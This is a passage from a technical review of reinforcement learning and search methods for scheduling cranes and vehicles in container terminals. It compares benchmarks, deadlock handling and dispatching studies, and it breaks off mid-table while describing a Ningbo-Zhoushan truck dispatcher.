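A learned crane scheduler usually makes one decision at a time in an event-based simulator. Suppose two yard cranes share a block and must keep a safety distance of two bays. Each takes five seconds to move one bay and 60 seconds to handle a container. At second 0, the left crane finishes a job at bay 6, while the right crane is at bay 12 with 30 seconds of work left. Trucks are waiting at bays 4 and 16, and a vehicle serving a ship is waiting at bay 11.

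When the left crane becomes free, the policy chooses its next action. The policy receives each crane's position and remaining work, and each job's bay, waiting time and type. An action mask removes bay 16, which is beyond the right crane, and bay 11, which is too close to that crane. The policy can then choose only bay 4 or, if the design includes it as an action, waiting. Such a mask enforces only the rules that a programmer has written into it.

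The policy chooses bay 4 for the left crane, which will start there at second 10 and finish at second 70. The clock jumps only to second 30, when the right crane becomes free. If the reward is minus the total vehicle waiting time, it is −70 for this interval, because the truck at bay 4 waits 10 seconds and the other two wait 30 seconds each.

Now the right crane can go to bay 11 or bay 16. If it goes to bay 11 first, it also has to do bay 16, because the left crane cannot get past it in time. If it goes to bay 16 first, the left crane can take bay 11 after finishing at bay 4. The table shows the results, with waiting and travel counted from second 30.

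| | Bay 11 first | Bay 16 first |
|---|---|---|
| Last job finished at second | 180 | 165 |
| Total vehicle waiting (seconds) | 95 | 95 |
| Waiting of the ship's vehicle (seconds) | 5 | 75 |
| Crane travel (bays) | 6 | 11 |

The better choice depends on the objective. Going to bay 16 first gives the shorter makespan. Total vehicle waiting is the same for both options, but a terminal that prioritizes the ship or wants to save energy on crane travel would choose bay 11. A nearest-job rule always picks bay 11 here. A policy trained on makespan could learn to leave the bay 11 job to the other crane, but only if its input includes that crane's position and when it will be free.

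Researchers increasingly treat energy as a separate objective, as in *Crane Scheduling Problem with Energy Saving* (2025). Yard cranes account for 25 to 35 per cent of a container terminal's energy use and AGVs for about 1 per cent, according to research cited in *Simulation and Optimization of Collaborative Scheduling of AGV and Yard Crane* (2025).

### Learning inside a search

That last study also uses reinforcement learning in a different way. It simulates a U-shaped terminal, where AGVs drive into the yard and meet the crane beside the right bay, so the crane does not have to carry each container to the end of the block. The terminal has three quay cranes and six yard areas, each with 32 bays and two yard cranes.

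In this system, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of complete plans for the vehicles and yard cranes, and PPO only chooses which operator the algorithm uses to recombine or mutate them. The simulator runs each plan and returns its completion time, energy use and vehicle waiting time. No plan is best on all three, so the search ends with a set of plans that make different trade-offs, and a weighted ranking selects one.

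*Simulation and Optimization of Collaborative Scheduling of AGV and Yard Crane* reports that the selected plan reduced energy use by 3.42 per cent and waiting time by 4.87 per cent on average. Its abstract states that the method beat the comparison algorithms, but does not specify whether these percentages are relative to those algorithms or to another way of selecting the plan. The gains are small either way, and most of the method is conventional search. A fair test of the learned part would compare PPO with a random choice of operators, given the same number of simulator runs.

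Learning has a similar supporting role in *Hybrid genetic algorithm and Q-learning-based solution* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which allocates berths and quay cranes. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning approach for real-time berth allocation* (Jo and Moon, 2025) also schedules quay cranes, and includes uncertain ship arrivals and the cost of carbon emissions. *Study on the Multi-Equipment Integrated Scheduling Problem* (2025) uses a graph neural network, which represents jobs and machines as linked points, to help schedule quay cranes, vehicles and yard cranes together.

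### Five algorithms in eight loading scenarios

Most studies test a single algorithm on the researchers' own simulator, which makes their results hard to compare. In October 2025, Huang and colleagues at Leiden University and the Rotterdam company loadmaster.ai published *A Benchmark Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which compares five algorithms on the same loading task. The policy fills ship slots in a fixed order, choosing a container of the right type from the yard for each slot, and every relocation reduces its reward. With several quay cranes, each crane has its own next slot, a clock tracks when each will be free, and total operation time becomes a second objective.

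| Scenario | Ship slots | Yard slots | Containers to load | Container types | Cranes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 45 | 200 | 45 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 45 | 45 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 45 | 200 | 45 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 8 | 5 |

In all scenarios except 3 and 6, the containers to be loaded fill the entire yard. A real yard needs free slots, or the crane would have nowhere to put a relocated container. The simulator also has no rule against cranes crossing, so the results don't measure how well the algorithms handle interference between cranes.

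Huang and colleagues added action masks to five algorithms: DQN, QR-DQN, PPO, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that learns the spread of possible returns for each action as well as the average. TRPO is PPO's predecessor and limits the size of each policy update more strictly. A2C trains a policy together with a value network, called the critic. The team trained each algorithm ten times in each single-crane scenario and 30 times in each multi-crane scenario.

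All five algorithms did about equally well in the simplest scenarios. The differences grew with more container types and larger yards, where TRPO and PPO did best. TRPO needed the fewest relocations in scenario 5, around 193 for 200 containers. DQN and QR-DQN converged to poorer policies in some of the small scenarios, and A2C was consistently the worst with one crane.

Huang and colleagues suggest that A2C did badly because it looks only five steps ahead. To judge whether an action was better than expected, it computes

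Âₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁴ rₜ₊₅ + γ⁵ V(sₜ₊₅) − V(sₜ)

The first five terms are rewards from the simulator, and the critic's estimate V(sₜ₊₅) covers everything later. Suppose the policy takes a container from one stack, leaving a buried container as the only one that will fit a slot 20 steps later. The relocations needed to reach it appear in none of the five rewards, so A2C can learn from them only if the critic already predicts them, which it doesn't early in training.

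PPO and TRPO use generalised advantage estimation, which combines look-aheads of many lengths:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the critic's prediction error 20 steps later still has 29 per cent of its full weight. The policy can therefore learn about a distant penalty before the critic has learned to predict it.

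This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it by running A2C with a longer look-ahead. It also cannot fully account for the results. DQN and QR-DQN normally use one actual reward before relying on an estimate, fewer than A2C does, yet QR-DQN did about as well as PPO under central control with five cranes.

Huang and colleagues evaluated each policy on the scenario it had trained on. They report no test on an unseen scenario and no comparison with a dispatching rule or a search method. Like the network of Wei and colleagues, theirs accepts only one input length. The input has five numbers for each ship and yard slot, which makes 450 in scenario 1 and 2,000 in scenario 5, plus the details of the slot to be filled.

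### One agent for all cranes, or one per crane

The benchmark also compares two ways of controlling several cranes. In the central version, a single agent chooses a container and a crane as a pair, so 200 containers and five cranes give up to 1,000 possible actions. In the other, each crane is an agent that chooses only its own container, from at most 200. If several cranes are free at once, they act in a fixed order, for example by their position along the ship.

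These separate agents all use the same policy network, and each receives the same full description of the ship, yard and cranes as the central agent. The comparison therefore tests the effect of changing what picks the crane, but not how cranes would perform if each had only local information.

The table gives the averages for scenario 8, with operation time in seconds.

| Algorithm | Time, central | Time, separate | Relocations, central | Relocations, separate |
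|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 3,519.9 | 3,431.0 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| PPO | 3,616.5 | 3,532.6 | 95.5 | 97.9 |
| QR-DQN | 3,607.2 | 3,628.6 | 94.8 | 97.9 |
| DQN | 3,702.6 | 3,603.4 | 104.4 | 100.9 |
| A2C | 3,699.7 | 3,753.2 | 107.9 | 117.3 |

TRPO finished 2.5 per cent sooner with separate agents, while A2C finished 1.4 per cent later. Given the spread over 30 training runs, TRPO's difference is about seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). A2C's difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it may well be due to chance. In scenario 7, with three cranes, A2C was faster with separate agents, at 6,451.8 seconds compared with 6,518.2.

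Central control, however, needed fewer relocations with every algorithm except DQN, and for A2C the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. Huang and colleagues propose that being able to choose the crane helps the central agent find containers that are easy to reach. They add that it may learn to avoid relocations more readily than delays because relocations affect the reward more often. The separate agents' times may have been shorter because they had fewer actions to learn, though the benchmark doesn't isolate that effect.

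Neither central control nor separate agents did better in every case. In scenario 7, TRPO did better on both measures with separate agents, while QR-DQN did better on both with central control. Results usually depended more on the algorithm than on the type of control. With five cranes under central control, TRPO was 5 per cent faster than A2C and needed 19 per cent fewer relocations.

A later Leiden thesis, *Attention-based Reinforcement Learning for the Container Stowage Planning Problem* (Wilk, 2026), addresses some of the benchmark's gaps. It keeps a central agent that chooses container-crane pairs, but divides the ship and the yard into one zone per crane. Cranes that stay in their own zones never cross, though two could still come too close at a boundary, and a crane with little work in its zone cannot help a busy neighbouring crane.

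Wilk's policy is attention-based, so it can accept a yard of any size. It outperformed DQN and PPO policies with ordinary fixed-input networks on medium and large problems, but those policies did as well or better on small ones. In zero-shot tests on larger yards, Wilk's policy worked reasonably well unless its training scenario had been too small or too uniform.

The thesis also includes a genetic algorithm, which does not use learning. The policy was much faster on large problems, but part of the genetic algorithm's slowness comes from Wilk's implementation, which ran on a single processor thread.

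### A strong method without learning

Wang and colleagues set a higher standard for yard-crane scheduling with iterated greedy search, which repeatedly takes a plan apart and rebuilds it.

1. A simple rule puts the jobs in order of their estimated finishing times, adjusted for how urgent they are.
2. The search removes several jobs at random, 12 in one version, and changes the transfer points of up to two others.
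3. It puts each removed job back at the position where it adds least to the total cost, then picks the best transfer point for each job whose point it had changed.
4. It swaps pairs of jobs and tries other transfer points until no such change helps.
5. It keeps the new plan if it is the best so far. A worse plan replaces the current one with probability e⁻ᵈ, where d is the percentage by which it exceeds the best cost, so a plan 1 per cent worse has a 37 per cent chance.

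Steps 2 to 5 repeat until time runs out. The objective to minimize is a weighted sum of delays and the time containers or vehicles occupy transfer points.

Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the useful swaps in step 4 exchanged two jobs of the same type, for example two containers going from the yard to a ship. Swapping jobs of different types tends to send the crane from one end of the block to the other. The fastest version therefore tries all swaps within a type but only 5 per cent of the rest, which saves time with almost no loss of quality.

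The tests used 720 random cases with one crane, most of them in a block of 42 bays, ten rows and four tiers. The 240 small cases had five or ten containers each. The commercial solver CPLEX, given up to an hour per case, found the best plan in 221 of these small cases. The three improved versions of iterated greedy search each found it in 229, taking less than four seconds per case.

For larger cases the optimum is unknown, so the next table gives the average excess over the best plan found by any method. GRASP, the strongest earlier method, repeatedly builds a plan with some randomness and improves it by local search. Both methods had the same computing time.

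| Containers | Computing time (seconds) | GRASP | Basic iterated greedy | Best iterated greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.5 | 1.20% | 0.59% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 31.3 | 11.08% | 6.52% | 0.53% |
| 200 | 169.6 | 16.07% | 12.09% | 1.14% |

The best version beat GRASP in 546 of the 720 cases and matched it in the other 174. The gap between the two columns on the right also shows how much a baseline's performance depends on the work put into it. A learned policy could beat the basic version by 9 per cent on 200 containers and still lose to the best one.

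Wang and colleagues report no results for a learned policy on these 720 cases, and the Leiden benchmark includes no search method, so the two sets of results do not show whether learning or search performs better. The problems also differ. Wang and colleagues model a single crane, so there is no interference between cranes, and their search is given all jobs, arrival times and relocations in advance. They leave multiple cranes and uncertain arrival times to future work.

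A learned policy is most likely to beat search under those conditions, because it can respond immediately when a truck arrives unannounced. But search can also react by replanning. The best version needed only 6.5 seconds for 15 containers, so a terminal could rerun it on the next 15 jobs while the crane handles the current one. A convincing test of a learned yard-crane scheduler would compare it with a replanning search that has the same information about coming arrivals and follows the same rules for crane interference.

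## Dispatching vehicles, routing them and coordinating them with cranes

Even a good crane schedule fails if no vehicle is there when the crane needs one. To get vehicles there in time, dispatching gives each free vehicle its next job, routing chooses its path and when it may enter each stretch of road, and joint scheduling times vehicles and cranes together. For example, when an AGV has just delivered a container to block 3, the dispatcher might send it to quay crane 2. The router might then choose the northern lane because two other AGVs are about to cross the southern one. A joint scheduler would also check when quay crane 2 will have a container ready and which yard crane will be free to receive it.

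Most learned planners handle only one of dispatching, routing and crane coordination, and simplify the rest. Dispatching studies often assume that every vehicle takes the shortest path, and routing studies usually take the destinations as given.

### Dispatching with a table of rules

The earliest learned dispatchers used Q-learning, a predecessor of DQN that stores action values in a table instead of a neural network. Zeng, Yang and Lai used it to share yard trailers (trucks that work inside the terminal) among the quay cranes serving a ship in *Models and algorithms for multi-crane oriented scheduling method in container terminals* (2009).

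Zeng, Yang and Hu (2011), in *A Method Integrating Simulation and Reinforcement Learning for Operation Scheduling*, used Q-learning to choose among three dispatching rules. When a trailer becomes free, it can go to the quay crane that has waited longest, take the container with the longest travel time, or stay with a fixed quay crane. The state is the number of quay cranes waiting, so with six cranes the policy is a table of 18 numbers.

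The numbers are costs, measured in crane waiting time, so lower is better. The program picks rule a in state s with probability

p(a | s) = (1/Q(s, a)) / Σ_b (1/Q(s, b))

If one rule has a cost of 1 and the other two each have a cost of 10, it picks the lowest-cost rule 83 per cent of the time and one of the worse rules the other 17 per cent.

The table gives the average waiting time of quay cranes, in minutes, for a simulated unloading job with six quay cranes and 400 containers.

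| Dispatching method | 25 trailers | 30 trailers | 35 trailers | 40 trailers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quay crane | 6.99 | 3.85 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Longest travel time | 3.84 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Longest-waiting crane | 2.73 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Q-learning | 2.83 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Q-learning beat every rule used alone, except with 25 trailers, the fewest tested. It chose the longest-waiting crane in 80 to 90 per cent of decisions, so most of its performance comes from that one rule. Its occasional random use of worse rules may explain why it lost with 25 trailers. The pattern was the same in a similar test on yard cranes, where Q-learning was best when trailers arrived every five or six minutes but not when they arrived every three or four.

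Zeng and colleagues also used Q-learning for yard cranes and trailers together. With 300 containers and two quay cranes, its makespan was 4.25 per cent above a theoretical lower bound, compared with 10.29 per cent for the best of nine fixed pairs of rules. With five quay cranes, the two methods were closer, at 5.46 and 8.40 per cent above the bound.

However, tabu search did better than Q-learning in all ten scenarios in which Zeng and colleagues compared them. Tabu search improves a plan through small changes and temporarily forbids reversing them, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same plans. For 600 containers, it came within 6.92 per cent of the bound after 106 minutes of computing, while Q-learning came within 7.38 per cent after 287 minutes. Zeng and colleagues argue that learned rules can adjust to delays and breakdowns, whereas a fixed plan cannot. This is plausible, but they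 did not test it by adding delays to the comparison.

### From a table to a deep Q-network

A count of waiting cranes leaves out where the vehicles are, how far each container has to go and how long it has waited. Adding these to a table would create so many rows that most would never come up in training. *Multi-AGV Dynamic Scheduling in an Automated Container Terminal* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaced the table with a deep Q-network.

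The simulation models a terminal in Shanghai where eight quay cranes, 12 AGVs and eight yard cranes unload 96 containers from each of four ships. The network receives the number of waiting containers, their average waiting time and average travel distance, and the position and status of every AGV. Each action pairs one of three rules with one of the 12 AGVs, so the network has 36 outputs. The rules are first come, first served; shortest task distance; and longest wait. The reward combines the AGVs' completion times with the quay cranes' waiting times.

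Zheng and colleagues report that the network outperformed a genetic algorithm and rule-based scheduling. The simulation included only import containers and no relocations. All roads were one-way, and every AGV took the shortest path.

The network's number of outputs depends on the number of AGVs, so a terminal that adds a thirteenth AGV needs a new network. The output layer also forces the 36 outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, although a single reward in the paper's example is 2.41. The outputs therefore cannot be the expected returns that DQN is meant to learn, even if their ranking proves useful.

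### What choosing rules gains and loses

A hyper-heuristic chooses among heuristics, or builds new ones, instead of constructing a solution directly. Both dispatchers above are hyper-heuristics. Jin's dispatcher for Ningbo-Zhoushan, by contrast, chooses the job directly.

Choosing among rules keeps the set of actions small, since a policy with three rules has three choices whether five containers are waiting or 500. Each rule is also sensible in some situation, so even an untrained policy avoids the worst decisions and training starts from a reasonable level. A dispatcher can also recognise what the vehicle is doing, although the rule does not explain why the network picked it.

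The disadvantage is that no policy can choose a job that none of its rules would select. An example from Zheng and colleagues shows how restrictive this can be. Five containers are waiting:

| Container | Waiting time (seconds) | Travel distance |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 55 | 284.5 |
| 002 | 186 | 247.0 |
| 003 | 255 | 278.9 |
| 004 | 78 | 203.6 |
| 005 | 396 | 279.4 |

The network chose the shortest-distance rule, which selects container 004. The longest-wait rule would have selected 005, as would first come, first served if waiting time is measured from a container's arrival. Container 002 could be a good compromise because it has the second-shortest trip and has waited more than twice as long as 004, but no rule selects it. Using averages in the state also loses information, so the network cannot distinguish two situations with the same average wait, even if one includes a crane that has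 been idle for ten minutes.

Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier method by Choe and colleagues in which a learned function compares two candidate jobs at a time. Repeated comparisons can rank any number of jobs, so the method needs neither a fixed list of rules nor one output per job.

Another option is to train a policy to choose among heuristics with adjustable parameters. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) did this in *A deep reinforcement learning based hyper-heuristic for combinatorial optimisation with uncertainties*. They tested the policy on terminal trucks with uncertain service times and on a packing problem in which items arrive one by one. They report better results than existing methods on both problems and claim that the policy is easier to interpret.

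A hyper-heuristic can also build new rules. Genetic programming treats a dispatching formula, such as queue length divided by distance, as a tree of operations and evolves better formulas by recombining parts of existing ones. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2024) combined genetic programming with reinforcement learning to dispatch port trucks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assisted Genetic Programming Ensemble Hyper-Heuristics for Dynamic Scheduling*. They write that existing dispatching methods generalise poorly and need much manual design by experts.

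Hyper-heuristics can also plan in advance, by choosing search methods to improve a complete plan. *Optimization Strategy for Container Transshipment Between Yards at U-Shaped Sea-Rail Intermodal Terminal* (Liu and Li, 2025) used Q-learning to do this for trucks that carry containers between the port's yard and its railway yard. The objective combined completion time with energy use. Q-learning gave the best result at nine of ten problem sizes, from 20 to 200 containers. At 40 containers, adaptive large neighbourhood search, which repeatedly removes and reinserts part of a plan, was 5 per cent better. At 200 containers, Q-learning was 19 per cent better than that method but took 133 seconds, compared with 70.

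The comparison also included a method that appears from its abbreviation to be another hyper-heuristic, based on bee colony optimisation. Q-learning beat it by only 2 to 5 per cent. This margin is probably a better estimate of what learning adds than the larger ones, which also include the benefit of choosing among several heuristics.

### Many vehicles on a grid

A longer route can be faster if it avoids waiting for other vehicles. At 5 metres per second, a 300-metre route with a 40-second wait takes 100 seconds, while a clear 400-metre route takes 80. *Routing automated guided vehicles in container terminals through the Q-learning technique* describes an early attempt to learn such delays. The method used Q-learning to estimate how long vehicles would have to wait for one another, then used those estimates to build a table of shortest-time routes for each set of quay crane positions.

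These routes take account of typical traffic but not of where each vehicle is now. More recent work often represents the site as a grid. Each vehicle occupies one cell, and at every time step it has five possible moves: up, down, left, right or stay. If xᵢ(t) is the cell of vehicle i at step t, two rules prevent collisions:

xᵢ(t) ≠ xⱼ(t)

not both xᵢ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) and xⱼ(t+1) = xᵢ(t)

Under these rules, two vehicles cannot share a cell or swap places by driving through each other. An action mask can remove moves into walls or occupied cells. Some methods only penalise collisions during training, which makes collisions rarer but still possible.

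A central policy for 12 vehicles with five possible actions each would have 5¹², or about 244 million, joint actions. The usual solution is for each vehicle to choose its own move based on a small square of cells around it and the direction of its destination.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HiRAD* (not the Huang of the Leiden benchmark), built a system of this kind for warehouses. They criticise ordinary grid models for assuming that every move takes the same time. In their model, a vehicle that starts from rest and stops at the next cell needs seven time units, while one already at top speed crosses a cell in two. If a plan counts both moves as one step, its predicted vehicle positions will soon be wrong.

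HiRAD divides each cell of a coarse grid into a ten-by-ten fine grid. A learned policy chooses the vehicle's direction on the coarse grid, and fixed speed profiles determine its movement on the fine one. Each vehicle has an exclusion zone of the two cells ahead of it and those to its left, right and rear. If two vehicles' zones conflict, the lower-priority vehicle must stop before it enters the other's zone. Priority depends mainly on speed, so a moving vehicle rarely has to brake for a stationary one.

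Huang, Wu and colleagues report that HiRAD reduced makespan by 45 to 63 per cent on random maps and two warehouse maps. These results may not carry over to container terminals. The driverless vehicles in the U-shaped terminal discussed below are 13 metres long and keep 5 metres apart, so each needs a cell about 18 metres long. Vehicles of that size also need room to turn, whereas vehicles in the warehouse model can stop at the centre of a cell and change direction there.

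### A deadlock at a junction

Vehicles can obey every collision rule and still block one another for good. Picture a junction of four cells, A, B, C and D, arranged clockwise in a square. Four AGVs arrive from different sides, and each has to cross two cells:

- AGV 1 needs A, then B.
- AGV 2 needs B, then C.
- AGV 3 needs C, then D.
- AGV 4 needs D, then A.

At step 1 all four cells are empty, so every AGV enters its first cell. At step 2, AGV 1 is waiting for AGV 2 to leave B, 2 is waiting for 3, 3 for 4, and 4 for 1, so none can move forward. If other vehicles have closed up behind them, none can reverse either. An action mask then lets each policy choose only to stay, so better training can no longer help.

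Some grid models would let all four vehicles move at once because no two of them swap places. Real vehicles need a safety gap and brake at slightly different moments, so a terminal normally can't let a vehicle enter a cell until the cell is empty. A simulator that permits the simultaneous move would hide the deadlock during training.

Reservations prevent this deadlock. An AGV may enter the junction only when it has reserved both of its cells and the space beyond them, and it holds them until it has left. AGV 1 reserves A and B, and AGV 3 reserves C and D. They enter at step 1, move to their second cells at step 2 and leave at step 3. AGVs 2 and 4 then reserve their cells, enter at step 4 and leave at step 6. No vehicle stops inside the junction to wait for a cell, so no circle of waiting vehicles can form there. The reservation must include the space beyond the junction because otherwise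 a queue on the exit road could leave AGV 1 standing in B.

HiRAD's exclusion zones have a similar effect at this junction because they reserve the two cells ahead of each vehicle. A longer circle of waiting vehicles, such as one around an entire yard block, would extend beyond those two cells and perhaps beyond every vehicle's local view.

A central planner can prevent longer deadlocks by giving each AGV a complete path with times. If AGV i leaves a cell at time oᵢ and AGV j is next to enter it, at time eⱼ, the planner requires

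eⱼ ≥ oᵢ + g

where g is the safety gap. One common approach plans the vehicles one after another and treats the times already booked as moving obstacles. A set of paths that meets this condition from start to finish contains no deadlock, because every vehicle reaches its destination in the plan.

This guarantee holds only while the vehicles keep to their scheduled times. If AGV 1 is ten seconds late, AGV 2 may reach their shared cell first. The controller can then replan, or it can keep the planned order at each cell, which avoids deadlock but passes the delay on to other vehicles. Huang, Wu and colleagues argue that replanning a whole fleet after every deviation is too slow, so they use learned local decisions instead. A terminal could combine the two approaches by having a learned policy propose moves and a reservation system approve them.

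### Several vehicles that learn at once

If each vehicle learns its own policy, the other vehicles become part of its environment, and their behavior changes as they learn too. Suppose two AGVs reach a single-lane road from opposite ends. An AGV that waits loses three minutes. An AGV that enters loses one minute if the other waits and ten if the other also enters.

Early in training, AGV 2 happens to wait 90 per cent of the time. AGV 1's expected loss from entering is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 minutes, so it learns to enter. Meanwhile AGV 2 learns from its own experience and begins to enter 90 per cent of the time. The expected loss for AGV 1 rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 minutes, although the road and its own choice are the same as before. In symbols, AGV 1 faces the transition probabilities

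P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s)

where the sum runs over AGV 2's actions. Whenever training changes π₂, P₁ changes as well. Stored experience, which makes DQN efficient, then describes an opponent that no longer exists.

Central training with separate execution reduces the problem. During training, a critic takes the state of the whole simulated terminal and the actions of all vehicles as input, and learns a joint value Q(s, a₁, a₂, …). In the example, it learns separate values for "both enter" and "only AGV 1 enters", and these stay correct however often AGV 2's policy changes. The critic's values guide the updates to each vehicle's policy. The terminal doesn't need the critic during operation, because each policy uses only its vehicle's local observations.

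This only partly solves the problem. When a decision has consequences many steps later, the joint value still depends on how all the vehicles will act in the meantime, and that changes during training. A good critic also does not guarantee coordination. If two AGVs have the same policy and equivalent observations, both may enter the lane, so they still need a priority rule or some communication.

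HiRAD largely avoids the difficulty by training one vehicle alone on random maps and copying its policy to the whole fleet. Each vehicle then treats the others as moving obstacles, and the priority rules resolve conflicts that the policy never learned to handle. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained several agents in simulation. They used existing dispatching heuristics to guide exploration, so the agents had less to discover by chance. For container terminals, *PortAgent* (2025), a paper on a dispatching agent based on a large language model, cites a study that uses multi-agent learning to plan conflict-free AGV paths.

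### Cranes and vehicles in one graph

Separate policies for cranes and vehicles can conflict, so some planners schedule both with a single policy. *Study on the Multi-Equipment Integrated Scheduling Problem*, from January 2025, uses a graph neural network and PPO to do this for a U-shaped terminal, with the objective of minimizing the makespan. Half of the containers are imports and half are exports, which pass through the same machines in reverse order.

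Each node in the graph is one operation, so a container has three nodes. Fixed arrows connect a container's operations in the order they must happen. Other arrows connect successive operations on the same machine. The graph starts without these machine arrows because no machine has a schedule yet, and each decision adds more of them.

An import container has operations Q1 → V1 → Y1 and an export container has Y2 → V2 → Q2, where Q, V and Y stand for quay crane, vehicle and yard crane. If one vehicle carries both containers in that order, the graph gains an arrow from V1 to V2. If a quay crane operation takes 45 seconds, a vehicle operation 60 and a yard crane operation 40, V1 ends at second 105 and Y2 at second 40, so V2 can start at second 105 and Q2 ends at second 210.

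The policy makes each decision in four steps:

1. Every node starts with two numbers, its actual or earliest possible finishing time and a flag for whether it already has a place in the schedule. Each machine has two as well: when it will be free and how long it would need for the operation.
2. The network updates each node's description h by adding those of the nodes whose arrows lead to it: hⱼ′ = MLP((1 + ε) hⱼ + Σ hᵤ), where MLP is a small neural network and ε a learned number. It does this twice, so information travels two arrows, and then averages all the nodes to describe the schedule as a whole.
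3. One part of the policy picks an operation, and a mask removes those already scheduled or not yet allowed.
4. Another part picks a machine that can carry it out.

A plan for 100 containers takes 300 such decisions. The reward for each decision is the estimated makespan before it minus the estimated makespan after it. With a discount factor of 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out, so the rewards add up to a constant minus the final makespan. Maximizing the total reward therefore still minimizes the final makespan, and the policy gets feedback after every decision.

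The next table compares the learned policy with NSGA-II, the strongest of the three genetic-algorithm search heuristics tested. Results are averages over 100 random cases per size. Training used at most 30 containers, so the last three rows are zero-shot tests on larger cases.

| Containers | Quay cranes / vehicles / yard cranes | Makespan, learned (s) | Makespan, NSGA-II (s) | Difference | Computing time, learned / NSGA-II (s) |
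|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 / 2 / 4 | 148 | 145 | +2% | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| 10 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 207 | 234 | −12% | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| 20 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 443 | 480 | −8% | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| 30 | 4 / 10 / 8 | 446 | 520 | −14% | 3.1 / 1.2 |
| 50 | 8 / 15 / 10 | 625 | 733 | −15% | 7.3 / 2.6 |
| 100 | 4 / 10 / 4 | 1,444 | 1,780 | −19% | 16.0 / 6.8 |
| 100 | 8 / 15 / 10 | 1,273 | 1,610 | −21% | 20.2 / 7.1 |

The policy lost to two of the heuristics at the smallest size, although the paper states that it consistently outperforms them. At larger sizes it had a clear lead but used two to three times as much computing time. A genetic algorithm usually improves if it runs longer, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same computing time.

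There is also no optimum or lower bound for comparison, and a rough calculation suggests that better plans may exist. In the largest case, eight quay cranes at 45 seconds per container need about 560 seconds for 100 containers, and ten yard cranes at 40 seconds need 400. Fifteen vehicles at 60 seconds per trip need 400, or 800 if they return empty each time. The learned plan takes 1,273 seconds. Some waiting is unavoidable, and the terminal limits how many vehicles may enter the yard. But the makespan is only 12 per cent shorter than in the row above, which has half as many quay cranes and less of everything else.

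The graph also simplifies the handover between machines. Its arrows fix the order of operations but do not keep a crane occupied while it waits for a vehicle. In the two-container example, the yard crane finishes with the export container at second 40, but the vehicle that has to take it is busy until second 105. A real crane would have to hold the container for those 65 seconds or start later, unless it could put the container down somewhere.

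Mixing imports and exports mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm. In ten runs of the largest case, unloading all imports before loading any exports took an average of about 1,720 seconds, while alternating between them took about 1,250. Alternating saved 27.5 per cent, mainly by reducing empty trips. A terminal may be able to get some of this saving with a simple rule that gives a vehicle an export job after each import job.

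The zero-shot tests changed only the number of containers and machines. The layout and the random ranges for handling times were the same as in training. The policy's lead over NSGA-II grew with problem size, but this could be because the genetic algorithm got worse on larger problems, not because the policy held up well. Comparing the policy with one trained directly on 100 containers would separate the two explanations. The tests included no late vehicles or broken cranes, and the paper leaves equipment failures, weather and ship delays to future work.

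## A truck dispatcher for Ningbo-Zhoushan port, in training and under changed conditions

The planner for the U-shaped terminal was tested on larger cases than in training, but its machines worked at the same speeds. *Container port truck dispatching optimization using Real2Sim based deep reinforcement learning* (Jin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents a truck dispatcher for Ningbo-Zhoushan port. They varied the number of cranes, trucks and tasks, and in one test they also changed the trucks' speed.

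The paper first appeared online in November 2023, so it is older than much of the work above. Its first author, Jin, received a doctorate from the University of Nottingham in June 2025. Jin's thesis adds checks on the simulator, results for a simpler network and a version with two objectives. All results come from simulation.

The objective is the sum of quay crane idle times defined in the first section. Whenever a truck finishes a job, the policy chooses a quay crane, and the truck takes the first task on that crane's list.

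### A simulator built from port data

The team built its simulator from the real terminal's records, an approach it calls Real2Sim, in the hope that a policy trained in it will need little adjustment at the port. The simulator is event-based and can represent up to seven berths, 28 quay cranes and 110 yard blocks. Its distances and crane speeds follow those of the Meishan terminal.

Crane handling times are random because operators differ in skill and the crane has to move a different distance each time. On open roads, loaded trucks drive at 30 to 40 kilometres per hour and empty ones at 40 to 50. On the road between two neighbouring blocks, the speed depends on the traffic:

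v = 30 − 2g for 1 ≤ g ≤ 10, and v = 10 for g > 10

where g is the number of trucks queuing at the two blocks. With four trucks there, a truck drives at 22 kilometres per hour, and with nine at 12. The policy therefore affects traffic through its own decisions, since sending many trucks to the same block slows them all down.

Jin checked the simulator in two ways. The first was to compare single elements, such as the driving time between two places or a crane's handling time, with the port's business data and with times measured from video. The second was to replay historical tasks and dispatching decisions and compare the outcome with what had happened at the port. Jin adjusted the simulator until the difference was acceptable, but gives no figure for it when describing these checks.

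The simulator also assumes that trucks always take the shortest path and that yard cranes serve them in order of arrival. It has no outside trucks, so it cannot reproduce the delay in the first section's example, where a yard crane was busy with an outside truck.

### Ten numbers for each quay crane

The policy receives nine pieces of information about each quay crane that still has tasks. One of them takes two numbers, which makes ten.

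| Information about the crane | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tasks left on its list | How much work remains |
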